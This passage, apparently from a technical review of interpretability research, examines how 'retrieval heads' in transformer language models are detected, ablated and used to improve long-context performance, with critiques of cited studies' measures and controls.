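| Random lists | 1,024 heads | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

The longer lists overlap far more than they would by chance, so the scores seem to measure something in common. But they hardly agree on the highest-ranked heads. In Llama, no head is in the top eight on all three scores, and in Mistral only one is.

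The top-64 lists of copying heads and query-focused heads share 32 heads. Random variation between test questions explains little of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their detection in Llama on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared at least 51 heads.

Different groups can also get different overlaps for the same pair of scores. Of Tran and colleagues' 32 contrastive heads in Llama, 27 are on their query-focused list and 16 are on their copying list. Only five of the 32 are missing from the query-focused list, so it must share at least 11 heads with the copying list. Zhang and colleagues counted eight. The groups used different questions to find query-focused heads, which may account for the difference.

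The disagreement may partly arise because some heads locate the passage while the model processes the question and others copy from it during the answer. This can't explain all of it, because the two scores Bayram compared both use needle tests and measure attention at the answer. One is based on whether a head's highest attention weight at the answer position falls anywhere on the needle. For the other, the model is given the correct answer token by token, and the score measures attention from those tokens back to the needle.

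Bayram measured the overlap of the two lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2, so lists of equal length would share about 36% of their heads in Qwen and 64% in OLMo-2. The rank correlation between the two scores across all heads in OLMo-2 was 0.54.

Yet disabling the heads that the simpler score selected in OLMo-2 destroyed retrieval. Such a list can therefore include heads that the model needs, even if the list is incomplete or other lists would also be reasonable. A claim about "the retrieval heads" of a model should include the score and cut-off used to select them.

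### Whether the set is fixed

All these scores average over many tests and produce one fixed list of heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that such a list misrepresents what happens as a model writes. They apply Wu and colleagues' two conditions to each token separately and call a head active at that step if it meets both. Their needle gives a "magic word", a new random identifier for each test, so no model can have seen it in training.

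In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of nearly eight. Over all steps, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28. If the sets are similar in size, about 44% of the active heads remain active at the next step.

These numbers show that the active heads change quickly. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that some heads copy a whole needle while others copy only a phrase such as "in Dolores Park". It is also compatible with the 12 heads they describe as always active, because a head counts as active in a test if it copies even one token.

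Lin and colleagues also claim that the active heads do not simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool. They compared the active heads at each step with fixed lists of the 20, 50 and 100 heads that score highest on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jaccard similarity fell from 0.351 to 0.211 and then to 0.124 as the list grew. They take the decline as evidence that even a long fixed list leaves out most of the active heads.

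The reported Jaccard similarity of 0.124 actually implies that nearly all the active heads are on the fixed list of 100. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set, which here is at least 100. If all 13 active heads were on the list, the similarity would be 13/100, or 0.13, the maximum for 13 heads. A similarity of 0.124 therefore requires an average of at least 12.4 of the 12.97 active heads, or 95%, to be on the list.

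The same calculation works for all five models in the paper. The last column gives the smallest possible share of active heads on the fixed list of 100, assuming Lin and colleagues averaged both figures over the same steps.

| Model | Heads in total | Active at least once | Active per step | Jaccard with fixed 100 | Minimum share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 238 | 12.97 | 0.124 | 95% |
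| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 149 | 9.69 | 0.096 | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 415 | 20.18 | 0.180 | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 172 | 6.20 | 0.061 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 176 | 6.13 | 0.061 | 99% |

As the list grows, the similarity falls because more of the listed heads are idle at that step, but the share of active heads that the list contains rises. By the same reasoning, the fixed list of 20 contains at least 54% of the active heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and the list of 50, about 5% of the model's heads, contains at least 81%. At least 138 of the 238 heads that were ever active are outside the list of 100, but together they account for less than one active head per step. The data are therefore consistent with a fairly stable pool of heads, different ones of which are active at different steps, plus many heads that occasionally copy a token.

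Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads can replace the active ones. At each step they ran the model once to find the active heads, discarded the token it produced, then disabled those heads and ran the step again. For comparison, they disabled the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the active heads made retrieval fail at nearly all input lengths and needle depths, while disabling heads from the fixed list or at random caused failures in only some conditions.

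This shows that the heads that copy a token matter for producing it, but not that they come from outside the fixed pool. The first method disables every active head by design, whereas the top 13 heads of a fixed list will include some that are idle at that step and miss active heads ranked lower. The scoring widens the gap because one wrong character in the long identifier counts as complete failure. Disabling all 100 heads on the fixed list, with 100 random heads as a control, would better test whether a fixed list is enough.

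A second experiment, at 5,000 tokens, disabled an increasing number of active heads. Other heads that had not been copying then began to do so. Once five or more heads were disabled, an average of 4.5 to 7 of these new copying heads came from the fixed top 20, counting only the step in each answer with the most new copying heads. The replacements resemble the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but they didn't prevent accuracy from falling from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled.

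For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, Lin and colleagues dropped the copying conditions. They scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens. As before, different heads scored high as the answer progressed, and disabling them did more harm than disabling heads from a fixed list.

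They also report that the model's final-layer vector predicts which heads will be active, and describe this as a sign of internal planning. A small trained network identified the heads active at the same step with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86, but the vector already contains those heads' output, so this is unsurprising. Predictions for later steps are more interesting, and the strongest correlation was still 0.93 one token ahead. However, a model halfway through copying an identifier is very likely to continue, and that alone could produce much of the correlation.

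Reselecting the heads at each step had a modest practical benefit. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of the input a model could see when it answered HotpotQA questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 0.56 with heads predicted at each step and 0.51 with a fixed set of five. The difference was under 0.02 in three other models, and in a fifth, Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed heads did better, with an F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.50.

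### Across tasks and models

Heads that help retrieve one kind of needle might be useless for other tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), using eight tasks that each require a model to extract a fact from US companies' annual filings. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked query-focused heads separately for every task. They then disabled the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

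Within each model, the damage spread widely across tasks, which is consistent with the tasks relying on a shared set of heads. Activation patching supported the idea that these heads carry the answer. When Anand and colleagues restored the heads' original outputs, the model regained a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of the log-probability it had lost on the correct answer. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads in the same layers did not have this effect. However, all eight tasks involve retrieving a fact from the same kind of document, so they are a weak test of how general the shared set is.

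The results were less consistent between models. The task whose heads did the most damage when removed often differed from one model to another, and one model's results accounted for only 2% to 15% of the variation in another's. The models were more alike in which tasks suffered when heads were removed, sharing 18% to 59% of the variation. Some facts are apparently hard for any of the models to extract without retrieval heads, even though each model has its own set.

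Wu and colleagues found that the positions of retrieval heads had a correlation of more than 0.8 between a base model and its descendants, but close to zero between unrelated models. The near-zero correlations are little evidence about whether unrelated models retrieve in the same way, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 7 in one model has no reason to correspond to head 7 in another, even if both models use the same method.

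In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to handle 32K tokens instead of 8K, using real and artificial versions of three tasks: finding an answer in one of many documents, combining facts from several, and citing the documents that support a claim. Training on artificial data largely produced the same retrieval heads as training on real data. Models trained on artificial data did better on the real task when their retrieval scores were closer to those of models trained on real data. But even where the heads largely matched, artificial data trained them less effectively. Zhao and colleagues conclude that having the right heads is necessary but not sufficient.

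Two studies of vision-language models reach opposite conclusions about whether retrieval heads also read text in images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports that the heads that read text in images are clearly distinct from retrieval heads, with Jaccard similarities of 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL-8B. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds substantial correspondence in Qwen3-VL-2B, where 13 to 15 of the top 20 heads are the same. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure, since sharing 13 of 20 heads gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.48, which is not so far from 0.347. The InternVL figure is much lower, and the two sets of heads do seem to differ in that model.

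### What attention patterns cannot show

Scores based on attention leave out the values and the matrix $W_O$, which determine what a head writes. A head could attend to the right token and write nothing useful, or even make the answer less likely. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) mentions copy-suppression heads, which respond to repeated tokens. Such a head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token that the model is about to write and makes that token less likely. If the model writes it anyway, the copying score still counts the head as having retrieved it.

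Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured how often the heads that attend to the right input also write information about it to their output. They gave four vision-language models prompts with several photographs and a question about one of them. They ranked each model's 1,152 heads once by how reliably the head attended most to the right photograph, and once by how well a small network trained on the head's output could pick that photograph out of 1,200. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads on one ranking were also in the top 100 on the other, where chance would give about nine.

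They then disabled groups of heads while the models answered questions about sets of 2 to 50 images. Disabling heads that appeared on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Heads chosen only for their attention had a smaller and less regular effect, and heads chosen only for their output had hardly more effect than random ones. The trained networks, like the probes of Lu and colleagues, may have detected information that the model never uses. The proportions may be different for text, since the experiment used images, but in both cases a head's attention weights don't determine what it writes.

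*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) defines retrieval heads by their output alone. A head qualifies on a prompt if the correct answer is among the ten tokens its output most strongly promotes, and it qualifies for a type of prompt if this happens at least 10% of the time. The definition does not depend on where the head attends, so the heads it selects may not be retrieval heads in Wu and colleagues' sense.

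Attention recorded in an intact model also doesn't reveal heads that would start copying if others failed. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the new copying heads started only after the researchers disabled the original ones.

The scores also cannot show whether a head is necessary at a particular length. A high copying score on a 50-token prompt would show that the head attends to the answer at that length too, but a researcher has to disable the head to test whether the model needs it.

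## Experiments that disable or amplify retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues masked (disabled) heads one group after another, starting with those with the highest retrieval scores, and ran the models on needle tests that had not been used to select the heads. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The tests used for selection covered 1K to 50K tokens. The masking curves give only one needle score for each number of masked heads, so they don't show whether the damage grew with length.

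The models first gave incomplete answers, typically once the researchers had masked the heads that scored above 0.4. A model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. As the researchers masked more heads, the models increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. This gradual failure fits the attention measurements, in which many heads copied only part of the needle.

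Wu and colleagues also looked at what retrieval heads do when an intact model fails a needle test. When the model invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is an attention sink. When it gave wrong information from the haystack, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. Masking imitates only the first kind of failure, because masked heads contribute nothing and so can't copy the wrong passage.

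Needle tests are artificial, so the team also had GPT-4 write questions and answers based on paragraphs from news articles too recent for Mistral 7B to have seen in training. They scored the model's answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. The losses were smaller than on the needle tests.

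Bayram repeated the needle experiment with other models and a stricter test. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, and an answer counted only if all five were right. Setting the output of 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B to zero cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while doing the same to 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy only to 0.58, and disabling random heads again had no effect. The scoring exaggerates the collapse, since a model that copies four of the five characters gets no credit.

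These figures are averages over inputs of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, with 50 tests at each length. OLMo-2's average of zero means that it failed every test, including those at 1,024 tokens. The model therefore needs these heads even when the fact is at most about a thousand tokens away.

### Written reasoning and direct answers

Wu and colleagues also masked heads while Mistral 7B answered questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts), and GSM8K (school maths problems). When the model wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), masking retrieval heads severely hurt its performance. It overlooked details in the question and made up others. When it answered directly, masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference.

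The researchers' explanation, stored knowledge, is plausible for exam questions but not for GSM8K, because the numbers appear only in the problem. A model of this size probably solves few GSM8K problems without writing out the steps. If so, its accuracy was already too low for disabling retrieval heads to reduce it much.

The contrast matters for studies of short prompts because those studies usually record one token, the model's direct answer. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", the answer comes from its weights, so masking retrieval heads would probably change little, and a circuit found on that prompt would not include them. Yet the same heads can become necessary when the model reasons in writing about a problem only a few sentences long, so the omission depends on the task rather than the length of the prompt. The direct-answer result also gives no reason to expect retrieval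 heads to be inactive when the answer is in the prompt, as "Mary" is in the indirect object task.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* supports this with later masking tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using four benchmarks of questions about images. A model can't answer most of these questions from memory. Masking retrieval heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 percentage points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it wrote out its reasoning. Direct answers therefore did depend on these heads when the evidence was in the prompt. Written reasoning may suffer more because the model has to consult the prompt repeatedly, or because it writes more tokens with the heads masked.

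### Slow and fast dimensions

The pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates fast and those it rotates slowly could matter differently to a retrieval head. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, first tested this by intervention. They argued that a head can't use the fast pairs to find something at an unknown distance. If a pair rotates by $\omega$ radians per token, its contribution to the dot product at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is

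$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\omega\Delta+\varphi),$$

where $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the two-number vectors and $\varphi$ is the angle between them before rotation. For the fastest pair, with $\omega=1$, the contribution changes sign about every three tokens. No choice of query and key can keep it positive at every distance.

They used the Wikipedia questions of Liu and colleagues, with 20 documents per prompt. They masked dimensions only in heads that gave more than half of their attention to the instructions and documents. Masking the 16 fastest of the 128 dimensions slightly raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Masking the 16 slowest lowered average accuracy from 54% to 28% in Llama, from 57% to 46% in OLMo-2 and from 59% to 20% in Qwen.

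Bayram added the controls that this experiment lacked. He zeroed either the slowest dimensions or the same number of random ones in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, out of about 84 detected in that run. All inputs were 4,096 tokens long.

| Dimensions zeroed per head, out of 128 | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
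| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers left accuracy at 1.00. It also raised OLMo-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.9% on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same treatment of 30 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 0.31 and raised perplexity by about 10%, so in that model the slow dimensions are used for more than retrieving passphrases.

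Bayram interprets the slow dimensions as encoding long-range position, but the numbers fit at least as well with the dimensions carrying the content that the head looks for, as Barbero and colleagues suspect, and very little information about position. The 32 slowest dimensions of an OLMo-2 head form 16 pairs, and the fastest pair turns by only about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens. The cosine of 12 degrees is 0.98, so a query and key that match in these dimensions match almost equally well at any distance in the test. If the dimensions do carry content, zeroing them stops the head from recognising the needle, and the experiment doesn't show that the head has a special mechanism for long distances.

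A related intervention uses RoPE to select heads rather than dimensions within them. In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads in which particular dimensions track long-distance dependencies. Ablating these "positional heads" impaired the processing of long inputs.

### Using the heads to improve a model

If masking retrieval heads makes a model ignore its input, the masked model can serve as an example of what to avoid. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run an intact and a masked copy of the model side by side and choose each token from

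$$p(x)\propto \frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)^{1+a}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{a}},$$

where *a* controls the strength of the contrast and rises when the intact model is uncertain. Suppose the intact model gives 55% to the answer in a document and 45% to a remembered answer, while the masked model gives them 20% and 80%. With *a* = 1, the document's answer rises to 86%.

One of their tests, NQ-Swap, supplies a single document in which the correct answer has been replaced with a different name, so a model that answers from memory gets it wrong. The method raised accuracy from 60.6% to 66.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.1% to 79.8% in Llama 3 70B. An older method that contrasts the model with a copy that doesn't see the document did better, at 74.2% and 84.7%. The masked copy can apparently still read some of the document. But the gain shows that masking retrieval heads changes how a model uses one short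 document, where it doesn't have to retrieve anything from far away.

RetMask, the method in *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026), trains a model to prefer its normal answers to those it gives with its retrieval heads masked. Ma and Okazaki had each model answer questions that people had put to chatbots, once intact and once masked. They then trained the intact model on these pairs of answers with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The table shows the change in average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. The Olmo models accept at most 64K tokens.

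| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.11 | +2.78 | +1.06 | +1.50 | +2.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +1.35 | +0.89 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.78 | +1.66 | +1.07 | +0.59 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.68 | +0.47 | – |

Only part of the improvement comes from targeting retrieval heads. In Llama at 128K, training against a copy with other heads masked gained 0.79 points, and training against a smaller model's answers gained 1.13. That leaves between half and two thirds of the full 2.28-point gain attributable to targeting retrieval heads. In Qwen3 at 128K, masking heads at random worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads. Llama's largest relative gains were on citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and ranking passages, from 13.7 to 18.2. Its score on plain recall was already 95 and barely changed.

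The training prompts averaged 64 tokens and the answers about 495. Masking these heads must therefore change a model's answers to short prompts in a way that is useful for learning to handle long ones. The gains did not consistently grow with context length. Llama gained about as much at 8K as at 128K, and the Instruct version of Olmo gained most at 8K. The retrieval scores of the heads that the researchers had masked in Llama also rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads.

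*DySCO* describes a method that requires no training. Before generating each token, the method runs the model partway through its layers and averages the attention of 16 query-focused retrieval heads. It selects the tokens that receive most of this attention, up to 8,192, then runs the full model and adds a constant, log *β*, to their attention scores in every head. This multiplies each selected token's exponential in the softmax by *β*. In the earlier example with 1,000 filler tokens, a *β* of 10 would raise the weight on "Lee" from 2% to about 17%.

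In Qwen3-8B at 128K tokens, the method raised scores by 3.5 points on MRCR (finding one conversation among many similar ones), 6.7 points on LongBench v2 (reasoning), and 3.5 points on CLIPPER (judging whether claims about a book are true). In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on HotpotQA at 128K rose from 46% to 52%. The extra pass makes generating text about 1.7 times slower.

Guiding attention with retrieval heads raised scores more than guiding it with random heads. On LongBench v2 at 64K, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 normally, 51.2 with attention guided by retrieval heads and 47.0 with 16 random heads. In a path-following task at 16K, where the model has to look up one link after another, the corresponding scores were 19, 33 and 20. Selecting the tokens once and keeping them for the whole answer gave only 23, which suggests that the relevant tokens change as the model writes.

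The path-following task also shows what the heads do when the model fails. As the input grew to 32K tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention, but the amount of attention they gave it dropped sharply. This fits the third reading, in which the heads work at every length but face more competition in long texts. However, the method boosts attention in all heads, so its success doesn't show that weak output from the retrieval heads caused the errors. At 32K, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score for complete paths only from 1 to 2, but it raised Qwen3-32B's from 21 to 33.

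### From damage to function

Zeroing a head puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with retrieval. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in GPT-2 small, but Gema and colleagues, Ma and Okazaki, and Bayram all used zeros. Masking too many heads also does general harm. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, masking the top 1% of heads left much of Qwen3-VL-8B's retrieval ability intact, masking 5% destroyed it, and masking 10% often made the model repeat the same phrase until it reached its output limit.

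Masking an equal number of random heads is the usual control, but it can also lower accuracy. On questions about long documents, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.2% intact, 5.7% with its retrieval heads masked and 32.2% with the same number of random heads masked. The control also depends on identifying the retrieval heads correctly. When Bayram zeroed slow dimensions in Mistral 7B, doing so in the supposed non-retrieval heads did more damage than in the retrieval heads and cut accuracy to zero. After he selected the heads again with a score based on copying, zeroing those dimensions in the retrieval heads cut accuracy to zero, while zeroing them in the other heads had no effect.

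*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* answers much of the objection with a narrower intervention. It left the retrieval heads running and blocked only their attention from the question and answer to the evidence. Performance still fell substantially. The heads could do everything else they normally do, so the loss must come largely from information they could no longer bring from the evidence.

Compensation by other heads causes the opposite error, making an important head look unimportant. Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in each of OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads, one head at a time, and found no effect, but zeroing them in all 30 heads together hurt performance. In Mistral 7B, zeroing slow dimensions in 30 of the 97 detected heads lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, in 60 heads by 22.5 points and in all 97 by 69 points. Testing only 30 would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.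 Lin and colleagues masked heads step by step and found that other heads started to copy when active ones were disabled. Ma and Okazaki think such compensation explains why RetMask's gains are smaller in Qwen3 and Olmo, where retrieval is spread over more heads, but they infer this from the distribution of retrieval scores and did not test it directly.

Removing a head can also improve retrieval. *SEAL* (2025) tested LongChat-7B on finding a number in a long list of lines and found that removing a single head could raise or lower accuracy by 20% or more. The heads whose removal helps presumably draw attention or output away from the right line, so masking a group of heads measures only their net effect, in which helpful and harmful heads may offset each other.

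Even a clean ablation shows only that a model needs a head, which leaves open what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often run together:

1. Removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. A probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
3. Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
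4. Moving that output into a different prompt makes the model do what the first prompt asked.

Quirke tested heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on short problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Disabling five heads in Qwen cut the probability of the right answer on time problems to about 15% of its normal value. On other tasks, the probability stayed at about 60% of normal or higher. Restoring the leading head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. By the usual standards, this head helps the model add and subtract times.

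He then took the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition and inserted it into one that asked for subtraction. The answer to the addition problem became about 3.4 times as probable. But output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target produced an even larger rise, 3.8 times, so the head's output seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way cleanly transferred the computation.

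The negative result is limited because the full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the positive controls didn't show that the test could detect a successful transfer under the same conditions. The heads also weren't selected as retrieval heads. An equivalent test for a retrieval head would use two documents with the same question and different needles. If the head carries the answer, moving its output from the first document's run to the second's should make the model give the first document's answer. Anand and colleagues restored heads within the same prompt, which corresponds to the third finding on Quirke's list but doesn't test the fourth.

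### The same heads at different lengths

None of these studies disabled the same heads with the needed fact both 50 and 50,000 tokens away, the comparison that would best separate the second reading from the third. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* comes closest. It identified one set of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B using 8K-token inputs and another using 128K-token inputs, then masked each set at the other length. Masking the 128K heads in inputs of 8K to 35K tokens reduced accuracy to zero for both text and image needles. Masking the 8K heads in inputs of 100K to 131K tokens left accuracy at 9.1% for text and zero for images. In a separate set of tests, the 128K heads were also necessary at every length and needle depth.

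The result is strong evidence that the heads needed at 128K are already needed at 8K. It is weaker evidence on whether the two sets of heads are interchangeable, because they overlap. Across six models, 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads found at 8K were still in the top 5% at 128K, and these shared heads could account for the damage in both directions. Masking only the heads unique to one length would show whether some heads specifically serve long inputs. The heads unique to each length may differ, since in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the image heads found only at 8K were in layer 33 on average, while those found only at 128K were in layer 52.

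Two other comparisons found little change with length. In *SEAL*, heads whose removal helped or hurt at medium length tended to have the same effect in long inputs. Bayram zeroed slow dimensions in the same 30 heads of Qwen2.5-7B at two lengths, and accuracy was 0.28 at 4,096 tokens and 0.22 at 8,192. This six-point difference could easily be chance, since repeating the shorter test with other random seeds gave values up to 0.34, though Bayram takes it as evidence that the dependence grows with length.

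There is less evidence from prompts under 1,000 tokens. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) measured retrieval scores with 0 to 512 tokens of unrelated text around the needle and still found heads above the usual threshold of 0.1. Those heads copy in short prompts, but the measurement doesn't show that the model needs them there. Wu and colleagues' results on maths problems suggest that it sometimes needs them.

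The main evidence for an effect of distance comes from Chiang and Yogatama. They put the question after the last document and moved the answer within prompts of fixed length, roughly 3,000 tokens, so that only the answer's distance from the question changed. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after they masked the 16 slowest dimensions of the selected heads.

| Model | Answer in 1st document | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th |
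|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 → 13.8 | 53.2 → 17.3 | 48.6 → 52.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.3 → 42.2 | 53.5 → 40.1 | 57.2 → 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 → 19.6 | 57.1 → 20.6 | 58.6 → 19.5 |

In Llama and OLMo-2, the intervention did heavy damage when the answer was far from the question and almost none when it was in the nearest document. The second reading predicts this pattern, which appeared here at a distance of only a few thousand tokens. In Qwen, the damage was the same wherever the answer was, as the third reading predicts.

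Even in Llama and OLMo-2, the selected heads may still have been working on the nearest document. The experiment removed only an eighth of each head's dimensions. Many of the remaining, faster-rotating pairs of dimensions also turn very little across about a hundred tokens, so a head could still use them to match the question with the answer. Other heads that specialise in nearby text could also have taken over. Disabling the selected heads entirely, with the answer in the last document, would show which explanation is right.

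## Evidence from training and model design

Developers usually train a language model on texts of a few thousand tokens and then on longer ones. Several groups have looked for retrieval heads before, during and after the later phase to find out whether the heads arise only then.

### The same heads before and after

Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B, which accepts 4K tokens, with a version trained further on texts of up to 80K tokens. They also compared Qwen1.5-14B with its chat version, and Mistral 7B with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that apparently started from Mistral's weights and uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. For each pair, they correlated the retrieval scores of the base model's heads with those of the heads in the same positions in the derived model. The correlations were over 0.8 within families and close to zero between them.

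The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a descendant model that had lost its retrieval heads and learned new ones elsewhere would look much like an unrelated model. Long-context training, chat tuning and conversion to a mixture of experts must therefore have left most of those heads in place.

The correlation doesn't show how well the heads work on long inputs. If three heads scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 before training and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 after, the correlation would be 1, even though every head now copied twice as much. The tests also used inputs of 1K to 50K tokens, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they scored Llama 2, which has a 4K limit, on the longer ones. If the 20 lengths were evenly spaced, only the two shortest fit within that limit. A model that writes nonsense beyond its limit copies nothing from the needle, so the base model's scores may come almost entirely from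 those two lengths.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, a later paper from a team at Tencent, tracked the heads as Hunyuan-A13B was extended from 32K to 64K tokens with 200 billion tokens of further training. Of the top 30 heads at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 once training was under way, and the overlap later rose above 93%. Meanwhile, the original heads' average score increased and more heads passed the threshold of 0.1. Across checkpoints (saved copies of the model), this average correlated with accuracy on RULER's question-answering tasks (0.90) and on LongBio, a test based on invented biographies (0.62). Almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with accuracy in this way, so the figures don't show that stronger heads caused the improvement.

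*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that the number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in training and then levelled off, while the model's RULER score at 32K tokens continued to improve. The later gains must have come from something the retrieval score doesn't measure.

### Small models trained from scratch

Hunyuan-A13B could already handle 32K tokens when the Tencent team began, so its heads might have arisen in an earlier round of long-context training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* rules this out for its own models, which researchers at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, trained from scratch. They first used 100 billion tokens in 4,096-token sequences, then 8 billion more in 262,144-token sequences.

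The smaller models have 0.6 billion parameters and come in three designs with the same number of attention parameters, divided into 16 heads of 128 dimensions per layer, 8 heads of 256 or 4 heads of 512. The researchers counted retrieval heads before and after the long-context phase. To make the 4K models usable on longer inputs, they multiplied the attention scores by a constant, which sharpens the softmax without changing the models' weights.

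They then repeated the long-context phase with every head's query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The last two columns of the table show how many points the models gained on RULER, first with these matrices frozen and then from training them too. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Heads per layer | Retrieval heads before | After | In both | Gain, attention frozen | Extra gain, attention trained |
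|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 | −0.01 | +2.19 |
| 8 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 | +3.97 | +1.85 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 | +7.35 | +2.32 |

Models trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens already had most of their eventual retrieval heads. This is the best evidence that such heads can form without long-context training. Training on long texts can still add some, since the design with 16 heads per layer gained three more on average.

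With four heads per layer, about three quarters of the improvement came while the attention matrices stayed fixed. The heads' attention could still change because the rest of the model learned to give them different token vectors. A researcher who looked only for changes in the heads' own weights would miss much of what the model had learned. With 16 heads per layer, the whole gain depended on training the attention matrices, and this design also acquired the most new heads. The two facts may be connected, but three designs are too few to tell.

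Models with fewer, wider heads retrieved better. Averaged over lengths from 4K to 256K, RULER scores were 31.3 with 16 heads per layer, 35.5 with 8 and 41.2 with 4. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points for the 16-head design. At 3 billion parameters, with only one training run per design, the model with the narrowest heads scored 35.9 and the one with the widest scored 50.9.

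On eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning with short prompts, the same two larger models scored 49.7 and 50.5 after further tuning. A developer relying on such tests would have no reason to prefer wide heads. But the widest heads were also ahead on RULER at 4K, so the contrast depends as much on the kind of task as on length.

Widening only the queries and keys of the smaller models raised the RULER score to 37.8, while widening only the values left it at 31.3. This suggests that narrow heads have difficulty picking out the right token rather than carrying its content. The comparison with the narrow design is imperfect, because that design has 16 heads per layer and these two variants have 8.

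### When the heads appear

Bayram looked for retrieval heads in 45 of the published checkpoints from OLMo-2's training, ranging from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that the heads form abruptly and late in training.

The earliest checkpoint, taken barely 2% of the way through training, already has about as many retrieval heads as the released model, in which Bayram counted 81 to 95. The first heads must therefore have formed before that checkpoint.

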